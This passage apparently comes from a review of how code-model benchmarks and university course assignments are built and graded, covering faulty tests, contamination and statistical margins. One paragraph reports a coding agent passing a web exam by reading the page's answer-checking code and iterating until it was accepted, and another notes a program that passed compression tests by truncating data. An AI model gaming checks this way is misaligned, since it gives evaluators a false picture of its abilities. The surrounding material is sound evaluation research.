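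Loose tests are still common. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined 4,487 successful attempts by recent models on five benchmarks. For each one, an AI agent looked for requirements that the program might violate and wrote tests for them. The reference solution had to pass each new test, and a second agent had to confirm from the description alone that the task required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the successful attempts violated a requirement. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

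In one case, the official tests checked that compressed data was shorter than a baseline, but not that it could be decompressed. One model's program just cut off the end of the data. Other failures are harder to judge, because some requirements are only implied, and the two agents may infer requirements that the description's author didn't intend.

### Why new assignments need the most checking

Nobody has debugged a new assignment yet, so its writer has no error reports or earlier attempts by models to learn from. HumanEval had been public for almost two years when Liu and colleagues reported the mistakes in its reference solutions, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified relied on many earlier attempts by models. If the tasks are held out, meaning that their makers keep them unpublished, outsiders will never be able to report faults in them.

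Faulty tests can also mislead people about contamination. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of new assignments, but one in ten assignments has a test that rejects every reasonable answer. If the faults are spread evenly, the model scores 72%. If it scored 80% on an old benchmark, someone might conclude that it had memorised some of the old problems, when the whole difference comes from the faulty tests.

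Writing tests specifically to grade the assignment seems to make grading fairer. For their whole-program tasks, Ding and colleagues had engineers write the tests first, using only each program's public functions, and then check that the specification covered everything the tests required. AI agents looked for remaining faults, partly by studying failed attempts, and repaired those they found. A language model then reviewed 744 attempts and, in 29 of them (3.9%), attributed at least one failed test to the task. Ignoring those failures would have turned only 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes.

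By comparison, Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected a reasonable solution in 24.0% of 789 attempts. The audit was done by the makers of DeepSWE, another benchmark of authored tasks. The two figures come from different judges and different models, so the exact gap means little. The 3.9% was also measured on tasks that had been through several rounds of repair, so it is weak evidence about first drafts.

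Ding and colleagues looked for faults only in failed attempts, but tests that are too loose let wrong answers pass. Yao and colleagues found requirements that the tests didn't check in five benchmarks, including DeepSWE. The makers of DeepSWE and two of the others had specifically set out to avoid weak tests. Whoever writes an assignment therefore has to read some of the answers that pass as well as those that fail.

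All this takes time. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours, about two hours per task, to review the 200 tasks that their final round of automatic checks had flagged. Trial runs with models are cheaper than human review and produce realistic mistakes, but using a commercial model sends the assignment to the model's developer before the evaluation begins.

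## What have studies with university course assignments found?

University courses already produce much of the material needed to test code models. A programming teacher writes a description that learners can follow, a reference solution and often unit tests, because hundreds of students may hand in answers in the same week. Researchers who use these assignments also know how difficult they are, since the course plan lists what students have learned by then. They can compare a model's mark with the marks of students who took the same test. Teachers also have reason to keep tests off the web, since students could look up the answers.

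A university assignment that looks private may already be public, because some teachers reuse tasks and some students post their solutions. Teachers also write assignments for people who attend the course, which can make the tests unfair to a model. In *LLMs Still Can't Avoid Instanceof*, Cipriano and Alves (2024) report that some Java tests at Lusófona University in Lisbon require the program to include the student's ID number, so that no two students can hand in identical answers. A model that hasn't been given a number will fail such a test.

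### Codex and ChatGPT sit exams

In *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2023) describe one of the earliest of these studies, which several of them carried out in September 2021. They gave Codex the exact text of every question from two introductory Python exams and ran its programs on the tests used to grade students. They corrected trivial formatting slips, such as a missing comma, and deducted marks for wrong submissions as they had for students. Codex scored 15.7 out of 20 on one exam and 19.5 out of 25 on the other, about 78% on each. This put it 17th among the 71 students who had taken both exams in 2020.

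The chance to resubmit made a big difference. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) reports that Codex solved only 10 of 23 questions (43.5%) on its first try. It did badly when a question banned a convenient feature, such as Python's `split()` function for cutting up text, because it often used the feature anyway. It also struggled to print patterns of characters when it had to work out the rule from examples.

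Denny and colleagues also tested Codex on the Rainfall problem, an averaging exercise long used in research on teaching programming. Codex wrote 50 programs for each of seven versions of the problem, and the programs scored about 50% on average. Many failed when there were no valid values to average. Codex can therefore fail even on a well-known problem, although these scores aren't directly comparable with the exam results, because Codex could resubmit its answers in the exams but not here.

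To make the grading fair, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam sheet for an undergraduate course on algorithms and data structures. The graders marked it alongside 200 students' exams without knowing which was ChatGPT's. ChatGPT narrowly passed with 20.5 out of 40 points. GPT-4 would have earned about 17% more points than GPT-3.5, roughly matching the average student.

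### Five chatbots on a Java course

In a much more recent study, *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) tested five chatbots on the tests and exam from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. About 300 students take the course each year. It teaches object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of classes, which are templates for objects that combine data with the functions that work on it. The course has two programming tests, in which students get 105 minutes to write a whole program, such as one for renting out laptops and tablets. The exam has 13 short questions and a longer one that asks for explanations.

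Lepp and Kaimre chose the chatbots that students reported using most, mainly in their free versions. They pasted in three versions of each programming test and ten exam questions per topic, all in Estonian and with no further instructions. The course instructor marked only the first reply, using the normal scheme, which gives zero to a Java program that doesn't compile. The course's automatic tests check only that the required parts exist, so the marks depend on the instructor's judgement of the code.

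| | Test 1 (out of 16) | Test 2 (out of 16) | Exam (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Students, average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| Students, median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |
| ChatGPT in 2025 | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
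| Copilot in 2025 | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |

The two low averages each come from a single program that didn't compile. Claude left out an import line, and Copilot put three quotation marks in a row. With those errors corrected, the averages would have been 16.00 and 15.67. The two programs scored zero mostly because the chatbots had one reply and no compiler, whereas students can compile and test their programs before handing them in.

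On the first test, the comparison with the average student also makes the chatbots look better than they were. Half the students scored at least 15.7 out of 16, which left almost no room to beat them, and a minority with poor marks pulled the average down. The exam is more informative because it leaves more room to outscore the students, who are not allowed to run code during it either. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than at least three quarters of the students, but none of the five chatbots reached the top tenth.

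The chatbots wrote programs better than they answered questions about them. The first programming test required an interface (a list of functions that a class promises to provide) and an abstract class (one that leaves some parts for other classes to fill in). The programs that compiled handled both almost perfectly. But in the exam, all five chatbots wrongly said that an interface can't contain constants, and four wrongly said that a class must implement an interface if it merely has a function of the same name.

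Lepp and Kaimre suggest that conceptual reasoning is harder for the chatbots than writing code. The form of the questions may also have contributed, because the exam often asked for every correct way to do something, such as declare a class. The chatbots tended to give just one, which is enough when writing a program. They did worst on questions about pictures, such as choosing the image that a piece of code would draw.

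The instructor also noticed that several chatbots used functions that the course doesn't teach, added functions nobody had asked for, or sorted lists in a way that students on the course would not have learned. These choices had little or no effect on the marks. The knowledge a student needs for an assignment therefore doesn't predict how a model will solve it.

### Working programs with poor design

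Unit tests check only a program's results, not the design flaws an instructor would notice at once. Cipriano and Alves measured both results and design, using six assignments from a second-year course in object-oriented programming. The course had used these assignments to grade students between 2018 and 2023. The grading software ran 10 to 16 unit tests per assignment and enforced design rules, including one about `instanceof`, a Java keyword that checks whether an object belongs to a given class.

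One assignment describes an IT company that employs consultants and human resources staff. Only consultants have an hourly rate, and the program must find the employee with the highest one. All three models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, handled this roughly as follows:

```java
for (Employee e : employees) {
    if (e instanceof ITConsultant) {
        // compare this consultant's hourly rate with the highest so far
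    }
}
```

The loop works, but if the company later hires freelancers who also have hourly rates, someone has to find this line and add another condition. The course teaches students to give every employee a function that returns the rate and let each class supply its own version, so that the loop doesn't have to change when a new kind of employee is added. Both designs produce the same results, so a test that only compares results would score them the same.

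To get a complete program, Cipriano and Alves kept prompting each model until it had supplied all the required classes and functions. They then fixed any compilation errors by hand and ran the tests:

| Average per assignment | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed | 8.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Compilation errors fixed by hand | 4.2 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Unit tests passed | 69% | 81% | 65% |
| Assignments that met the design rules | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

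None of the 18 programs passed every test, so all three models would have scored zero under HumanEval's all-or-nothing rule. The missing ID number explains some of the failures. GPT-4 passed 13 of the 14 tests for an assignment about managing flats, and the one it failed needed that number. Tartu's marking scheme allows partial marks, so five of GPT-4's six programs would have earned some. The 12 programs by GPT-3.5 and Bard would still have scored zero, because none compiled until someone repaired them.

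Meeting the design rules was only loosely related to passing the tests. GPT-4 met the rules on a banking assignment but passed only 7 of 13 tests, and it broke them on a railway assignment but passed 12 of 16. The paper may slightly overstate how often the models met the rules, because it prints a rule-breaking function by Bard from an assignment that the results table marks as a pass.

The models could also improve a poor design when prompted. When Cipriano and Alves told GPT-4 to avoid `instanceof` in the IT company program, it produced an acceptable design at once. GPT-3.5 needed three prompts and Bard four, and Bard's new version returned the salary instead of the hourly rate. The models had apparently learned that type checks are a common way to write such a program. Bard cited a public Java course as a source, and Cipriano and Alves found poor object-oriented design in that course's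 examples too.

An earlier study and its sequel, *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (2023), tested GPT models on Python courses. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had success rates of 52.9% and 70.6% on automatically graded exercises, and GPT-4 reached 82.4%. These scores show progress in passing the tests, but they don't measure how well the code is designed.

### Ten homework assignments in OCaml

In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) tested language models on 53 tasks from ten homework assignments, using both an automatic grader and human graders. The assignments came from a second-year course at McGill University. Functional programming relies on functions that call themselves or take other functions as inputs, where most Python programs would use loops. The course uses OCaml, and models have far less training material for it than for Python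 or Java.

Each prompt contained a whole assignment of up to 13 tasks. Nine models answered every assignment five times, giving 265 task answers per model. The compiler and the course's automatic grader checked the code first. Two experienced teaching assistants then rated it for correctness, algorithm design and readability on a four-level scale. An answer could reach the top level, mastery, only if it passed every test and followed the instructions about method.

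Those instructions matter because tests often can't check them. For example, a task may require tail recursion, in which a function's call to itself is the last thing it does, so that a very long list doesn't exhaust memory. On a short list, a function without tail recursion gives the same result.

These were the results for six of the nine models, in per cent of task answers. The middle column adds up the three levels below mastery:

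| Model | Mastery | Compiled, but below mastery | Not gradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3 | 16.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 18.5 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4 | 31.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 | 16.3 | 67.9 |

Zhang, Pientka and Si note that the best models exceed 90% on HumanEval and MBPP. They say the figures here are lower because their graders also judged quality and because the models had to do several tasks at once in a less common language. They don't report how many answers passed all the tests but lost marks for quality, so it's hard to tell how much each reason contributed. But the middle column shows that at most 17.8% of o3-mini's answers can have passed the tests and still missed mastery. The true share is probably much smaller, because most of the answers in that column were at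 the lowest level, where programs typically had logical errors or passed few tests.

Still, the teaching assistants found faults like those in the Codex study. GPT-4o used higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as inputs) in an assignment that prohibited them. In another that required them, o3-mini wrote unnecessary helper functions instead. Zhang, Pientka and Si take this as a sign that the models don't always understand the full specification. A model might instead understand a restriction but use the usual solution anyway, which would look the same to a grader.

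The strongest models mastered more than 60% of both the basic and the advanced programming tasks. They did much worse on the last two assignments, which involve programming language theory and include tasks such as extending a small interpreter (a program that runs other programs). Mastery rates were two to three times as high on basic tasks as on these two assignments, where the weakest models did not master any tasks.

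A course can also supply real student mistakes, which are hard to invent. The researchers took 150 faulty programs from the logs of the course's online editor, with the students' consent, and asked the models to repair them. The top three models achieved mastery on 78% to 82% of the syntax errors, 72% to 80% of the type errors (where a program uses one kind of data in place of another), and 67% to 72% of the logical errors. The prompts for logical errors also included the original task, so a model could write a new program instead of repairing the student's.

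A single reply can understate what a persistent student could get from ChatGPT. According to *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Popovici found in 2023 that ChatGPT solved 68% of the exercises in another functional programming course on the first try and 86% after follow-up prompts.

### When beginners write the prompts

In the studies so far, the model read the teacher's description, which is usually clear and complete. In *STUDENTEVAL*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 80 students who had finished a single Python course to write the descriptions instead. Most of the 48 exercises came from introductory course material. Students saw each function's name, its inputs and a few tests with the expected results, but no description whose wording they could borrow. Codex turned each student's text into a program, and if the program failed, the student could rewrite the text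 or move on. This produced 1,749 descriptions, about 36 per exercise.

One exercise turns numbers into letters and starts a new string at every −1, so that `[0,-1,1,-1,2]` becomes `['A','B','C']`. One student described the steps in order, including how to build a string and where to split it, and 80% of the programs generated from this description were correct. Another student wrote that each number stands for a letter and that −1 means "create a new string and add it to the list". A person could probably follow that description, but none of the programs generated from it were correct.

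Babe and colleagues then gave the descriptions to 12 models. The columns below separate students' first attempts that had failed with Codex, first attempts that had succeeded, and later attempts that had finally succeeded. The scores are pass@1 in per cent:

| Model | First attempt, failed | First attempt, succeeded | Last attempt, succeeded | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama Python 34B | 12.7 | 73.5 | 64.7 | 53.3 |
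| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 8.7 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.8 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| Phi-1 1.3B | 12.6 | 59.2 | 36.4 | 51.2 |

Descriptions that had failed with Codex also failed with the other models nearly nine times out of ten. Two experienced teachers had already removed the failed descriptions whose writers had misunderstood the exercise, so the cause was mostly the wording. These models are old, and current ones may handle a beginner's wording better. But a model that gets a high mark on a teacher's assignment was working from a prompt written by a teacher, so the mark doesn't show how well a student would do if they had to explain the task themselves.

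The small model Phi-1 nearly matches Code Llama on HumanEval but falls far behind on the students' final descriptions. Babe and colleagues suggest that Phi-1's textbook-style training data suits prompts written by experts. Soft contamination could produce the same pattern if that data included exercises much like HumanEval's. We can't distinguish these explanations from the table alone, and the gap could also reflect model size, since Code Llama is 26 times as large.

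### A perfect score on MIT's curriculum

Course material can also make a very poor evaluation. For *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams required for an MIT degree in mathematics, electrical engineering or computer science. They reported that GPT-3.5 solved a third of the curriculum, and that GPT-4, with specially designed prompts, solved every question in a test set without image-based questions.

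Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique of the data. They found that some questions were incomplete, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Nobody can properly solve a question that lacks necessary information, so a perfect score on a set containing such questions is a sign of a problem with the prompts or the grading.

The students also objected to few-shot prompting, a normal technique in which the prompt includes solved examples to show the model what kind of answer is wanted. According to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked*, they thought it amounted to letting ChatGPT cheat. Problem sets for the same course often contain near-copies of a question, and if one appears in the prompt with its solution, the model only has to adapt that solution. This contamination through the prompt would affect even a model that had never seen any MIT material in training.

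In slides, Drori (2023), one of the paper's authors, defends giving models solved examples and several attempts because people also learn in these ways. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do with help. It becomes a problem if the help contains the answer, or if the attempts continue until a grader that has the answer accepts one. The grader in this study was GPT-4 itself, which could also have wrongly marked its own answers correct. Unit tests would have removed the doubt about grading errors for the programming questions, but not for the others.

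Automatic checks can fail when the model is an agent that can explore its surroundings. *Let AI Take Your Exams* (2026) describes how Codex, a coding agent much newer than the 2021 model of the same name, took a ten-question course exam on a web page. The agent read the answer-checking code in the page's source and wrote programs to produce answers that would pass. It then filled them in, used the "Check" buttons to find what was still wrong, and continued until the page accepted everything. This takes considerable skill, but not necessarily the skills the questions were about, and it requires no memory of the exam. Courses must therefore hide tests from agents as carefully as from students.

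### Had the models seen the assignments?

Course exercises may already be in a model's training data. In *CSEPrompts*, Raihan, Goswami and colleagues (2024) used 219 Python exercises from coding websites and open online courses, including Harvard's CS50, so developers could have collected all of them for training. Models did better on the website exercises than on the course exercises. Copies of the website exercises in the training data might explain this, but those exercises were also much shorter, averaging 28 tokens compared with 158 for the course exercises.

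Most of the other studies used less accessible material, but none can guarantee that it was new to the models:

| Study | Assignments | Possible exposure before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Codex exams | Two exams that students took in 2020 | Unclear; OpenAI collected Codex's training files in May 2020 |
| Bordt and von Luxburg | One university exam | Similar exam questions and solved homework were online |
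| Cipriano and Alves | Six tests from 2018 to 2023, not published by the teachers | At least one is newer than GPT-4's training cutoff |
| Babe and colleagues | Mostly existing course exercises | The exercises were old, but the students' descriptions were new |
| Zhang, Florin and colleagues | MIT problem sets and exams | Likely for part of it, since MIT puts much course material online |
| Zhang, Pientka and Si | Homework from autumn 2022 | Possible, as the researchers acknowledge |
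| Lepp and Kaimre | Tests and exam questions that they had already used in 2025 | ChatGPT and Copilot had received them a year earlier |

Babe and colleagues made the most direct checks. They confirmed that none of the students' descriptions appeared in the Stack, StarCoderBase's training data. When choosing exercises, they also gave Codex only each function's name and inputs, to weed out exercises it could solve without a description. Codex succeeded about 5% of the time on average, but in 92.5% of attempts for a function called `exp`. A low success rate means that the model needs the student's text, but it doesn't prove that the exercise is new.

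At Tartu, better models are a more likely explanation for the improvement since 2025 than training on the test tasks. Lepp and Kaimre had entered the same tasks into ChatGPT and Copilot for the earlier study, and the companies might have trained on them. But Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which weren't part of that study, did about as well in the exam as ChatGPT and Copilot. ChatGPT also repeated one of its mistakes from the year before, making functions accessible to the whole program when the test required them to be private. It should have avoided this if it had learned a correct solution in the meantime. Exposure could still have contributed, since students may have pasted old tests into any of the five chatbots.

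Zhang, Pientka and Si argue that their evaluation remains meaningful despite possible contamination, because models can fail even on familiar tasks. This is a good reason to trust the failures they report. If GPT-4o can't extend an interpreter that may have been in its training data, it probably wouldn't do better on a new one. The argument doesn't apply to the successes, because the 69.8% of answers that reached mastery could include solutions GPT-4o had memorized. Neither the tests nor the teaching assistants could have told these apart from solutions it worked out.

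Student marks measure how hard an exam is for people who have taken the course, so a model that beats three quarters of the class has done well on a test of known difficulty. But the comparison also leaves open whether the model did so by remembering similar exams, as some of the students probably did.

Comparing old and new assignments from the same course would help, and two of these studies nearly had the material for it. Cipriano and Alves used six tests, some from before GPT-4's training cutoff and some from after, but didn't say which test came from which year, and six would have been too few anyway. Zhang, Pientka and Si also gave their models 50 questions about programming concepts, on which GPT-4o achieved mastery 58.4% of the time. Some of the questions came from the course in autumn 2021 and others from autumn 2024, several months after GPT-4o's release, but the published results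 combine the two years.

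## Does a lower score on new problems prove memorisation?

Suppose a model solves 60% of a course's old assignments, which may have been in its training data, and 50% of the assignments written this year. It may have remembered some of the old solutions, but the gap could also be due to harder new assignments, faulty tests or chance. Models can also be sensitive to the wording of a prompt, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Attributing the drop to memorisation requires ruling out these other explanations, and the usual comparisons of HumanEval with newer, handwritten sets do not rule them out.

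### Less Basic Python Problems

In 2024, Matton and colleagues commissioned Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. The writers all had experience of competitive programming. They could invent a problem or take inspiration from a textbook whose contents weren't freely available online, but they had to cite the book and couldn't copy from it. Reviewers checked that each problem differed from its source and that a web search didn't easily find it. They rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

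These were the results for seven of the 28 models, in per cent:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92 | 74 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 80 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 78 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84 | 75 | 54 | 4 | 3 |
| Codestral | 82 | 48 | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82 | 80 | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77 | 64 | 34 | 8 | 14 |

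Every model scored 15 to 43 points lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. Matton and colleagues suggest that the changes in rank may reveal models that had adapted to the public benchmarks. However, scores can differ a lot between two benchmarks even when neither is new. Mistral's code model, Codestral, scored 34 points lower on MBPP than on HumanEval, although both had been public for about three years.

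### Problems that a strong model failed

The writers were also told to produce problems that a strong internal model could not solve. This makes a new set harder, which lowers scores even if no model has seen any of the old or new problems.

Scores can fall without any memorisation if the new problems are selected because a model failed them. In an invented example, half of a large pool of new problems are easy and half are hard. Several equally good models each solve 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, an average of 67.5%. One of these models tries every problem once, and only the problems it fails go into the test. It fails 5% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones, so 92% of the test problems are hard. Another of the models would solve only 44% of the test, a fall of 23 points, which is not much less than GPT-4o's 27.

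Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on four sets of language questions. For each of 18 models, they discarded the questions that simple classifiers built on that model got right. In one set, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions that remained after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%.

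The filter also changed the models' ranking, and the new ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Models did especially badly on questions filtered by a closely related model. Human annotators had disagreed on many of the remaining questions, so a question that a strong model gets wrong may be ambiguous instead of hard. These models were much weaker than GPT-4o and none of the tasks involved code, so we can infer little about the size of the effect on LBPP, though its direction is probably the same.

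If Cohere's internal model belonged to its Command R family, LBPP should be unusually hard for the four Command R models in the comparison. The results show little sign of this. Command R+ lost 43 points, the largest drop in the comparison, but Claude 3 Haiku and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family lost just as many. None of the Command R models fell more than two places in the ranking.

In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) made their new problems harder without using a model to filter them. They sorted the mistakes that three models had made on HumanEval into seven kinds, such as overlooking a special case or being distracted by irrelevant detail. Annotators with advanced degrees in computer science then wrote 30 problems for each kind. GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval and 51.1% on this set. The new problems target known model mistakes, and their reference solutions average 15 lines,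 so the 40-point drop can be explained without memorisation.

Memorisation may still account for part of the drop on LBPP. The evol-instruct experiment couldn't determine whether it does, because separating the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty requires a different design.

### New problems of equal difficulty

One solution is to write new problems that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They gave each writer three GSM8K problems with a certain number of steps and asked for a new problem with the same number. They kept a problem only if someone else reached the same answer without seeing the writer's solution, which eliminated about a third of the 2,108 proposals. After an audit, they discarded more problems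 until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

They checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new. The participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave 14 other people 15 minutes for each set. These people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
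- They tested two models trained on data from before GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, which did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is weak because models that old can solve few such problems. The timed test could also have missed a modest difference in difficulty, since it involved 14 people whose results varied by about one problem. If anything, the new set looked slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and of the Mistral models did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on both sets. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them.

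Since the sets were well matched, difficulty is an unlikely explanation for these drops, but it's still unclear how the old problems had helped. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop.

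The researchers conclude that copies of the problems in the training data are probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept the versions of their models that scored best on GSM8K. A lower score on a well-matched set of new problems is therefore good evidence of contamination in the broad sense, which includes both practices, but much weaker evidence that a model memorised particular solutions.

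Annual competitions offer another way to correct for difficulty, because people's results show which year was harder. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used the AIME, an American competition for school students with 30 new problems a year. If a model's score on the 2025 problems would put it in the top tenth of contestants, its expected score on the 2024 problems is the score that put a person in the top tenth that year. Many models scored 10% to 20% above this expectation on the 2024 problems, which were widely available online.

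The models all answered the same 30 old problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A few problems that happened to suit models better than people would have raised every model's score. Still, programming teachers could use the same method with the marks of two successive classes. Matton and colleagues report no human results for LBPP, so no one can correct its scores this way.

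### Altered versions of old problems

It takes less work to alter an old problem just enough that the remembered solution is wrong. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had GPT-4 alter HumanEval problems in several ways and then corrected the results by hand. They called the collection EvoEval and tested 51 models on it. On average, the models scored 39.4% lower than on HumanEval, relative to their original scores. The drop depended heavily on the type of change:

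| Change to the HumanEval problem | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Combined with another problem | 78.1% |
| Extra requirements or steps | 58.7% |
| Retold as an unusual story or task | 50.2% |
| One small change | 5.0% |
| New problem with helper functions supplied | 4.9% |

Problems with the first two changes are harder by design, so the 39.4% average is weak evidence of memorisation. The small changes provide better evidence. For example, one HumanEval problem is to count the vowels in a string, and the altered version is to count only the lowercase vowels. The 5.0% drop in the table compares scores on 100 altered problems with scores on all 164 originals. But the models did better on the 100 originals that GPT-4 had altered than on the other 64, and compared with those 100 alone, the drop was 24.0%.

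Difficulty could still explain some of the 24.0%, because Xia and colleagues judged the altered problems to be about equally hard without measuring how people did on them. Their method may also have favoured GPT-4, because they revised each problem until two of GPT-4's own solutions gave the same results, which is nearly the reverse of LBPP's filter.

Comparing two kinds of model on the same altered problems gives better evidence of memorisation. Models trained to follow instructions scored an average of 7.6% lower on the set with small changes than on all of HumanEval, while base models, which lack that training, scored less than 1% lower. When GPT-4 only reworded the problems, the instruction-trained models scored 3.4% to 4.0% lower and the base models scored slightly higher. Greater difficulty can't easily explain this difference, because both groups attempted the same problems. Xia and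 colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models had adapted to HumanEval's exact wording, but instruction training may instead make models more sensitive to wording in general.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used stronger controls in their study of changed logic. Four experienced programmers compared each altered task with its original. They judged 91% of the pairs from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, to be about equally difficult. For BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, the figure was 79%. Harder and easier versions were about equally common among the rest. The researchers also made versions in which only the wording changed. These were the average relative drops:

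| Benchmark | Only the wording changed | The logic changed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 5.4% | 45.9% |

So neither wording nor average difficulty is likely to explain most of the drop, but that doesn't prove the models had memorised the original solutions. If they had, their answers to the altered tasks should closely resemble those solutions. For Llama 3.1 70B, which lost 36.8% on BigCodeBench, the average resemblance was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average includes successes as well as failures, but it suggests that the model mostly had trouble adapting to the new requirement and was not reproducing old code.

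The same study shows that a model can become worse at adapting without training on the test tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested it on the rest. It solved 27.6% of the original tasks, up from 25.9%. But their index of harmful memorisation, which multiplies the resemblance by the relative drop, rose from 0.07 to 0.18 because the fine-tuning had strengthened the model's habits in general.

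Altered problems can also hide contamination. Balunovic and colleagues argue that an altered problem requires the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has seen the original still has an advantage.

### Problems and models from before and after the cutoff

A lower score on altered problems is stronger evidence of memorisation if the same alteration doesn't lower the score on problems the model can't have seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues, who disguised whole software projects, checked this using tasks newer than the model. This control was smaller than the main experiment, with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 110 tasks. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden a real loss.

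One can also compare models with different training cutoffs. Suppose a model trained before the old problems existed scores 50% on them and 40% on the new ones, while a later model scores 80% and 55%. The earlier model can't have been trained on either set, so its 10-point drop measures the difference in difficulty. The later model drops 25 points, and the extra 15 need another explanation, such as contamination. The estimate is approximate because harder problems don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

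For HumanEval, the earlier model would have to date from about 2020. Models with training data that old, such as GPT-J, solved few HumanEval problems. They would probably solve almost none on a set as hard as LBPP, so their drop in score would be a poor measure of the difference in difficulty. The method works best when the new problems are only slightly harder than the old ones.

Difficulty can also interfere with tests that make small changes to a prompt and measure how much worse the output gets. Djiré and colleagues used this method and found signs of memorisation in StarCoder on the APPS benchmark, while most models seemed to generalise well on basic programming tasks. But all the models were more sensitive to the changes when writing unit tests, which Djiré and colleagues consider a more demanding task.

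### How much scores vary by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from all the problems that its authors might have written. If a model would solve a share p of all those problems, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. These are the margins for a model with a pass rate of 60%:

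| Number of problems | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 |
| 50 | ±14 |
| 164 (HumanEval) | ±7.5 |
| 500 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |

A model that scores 60% on ten assignments could therefore be anything from poor to excellent. A drop is even less certain than a single score, because both the old score and the new one contain errors. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% on the old type of problem and 50% on the new type. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs

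n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385 problems.

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 164 problems in each set, the chance of detecting the drop is only about 45%.

The drops on LBPP are too large for chance to explain. GPT-4o's 27-point drop is six standard errors. The changes in rank are less certain. Mistral Large led GPT-4o by 2 points on HumanEval, or about three problems, and on LBPP it was only about six problems behind third place. Its 13-point gap behind GPT-4o on LBPP is about 2.4 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. But among 28 models, one or two are likely to show a striking change by luck.

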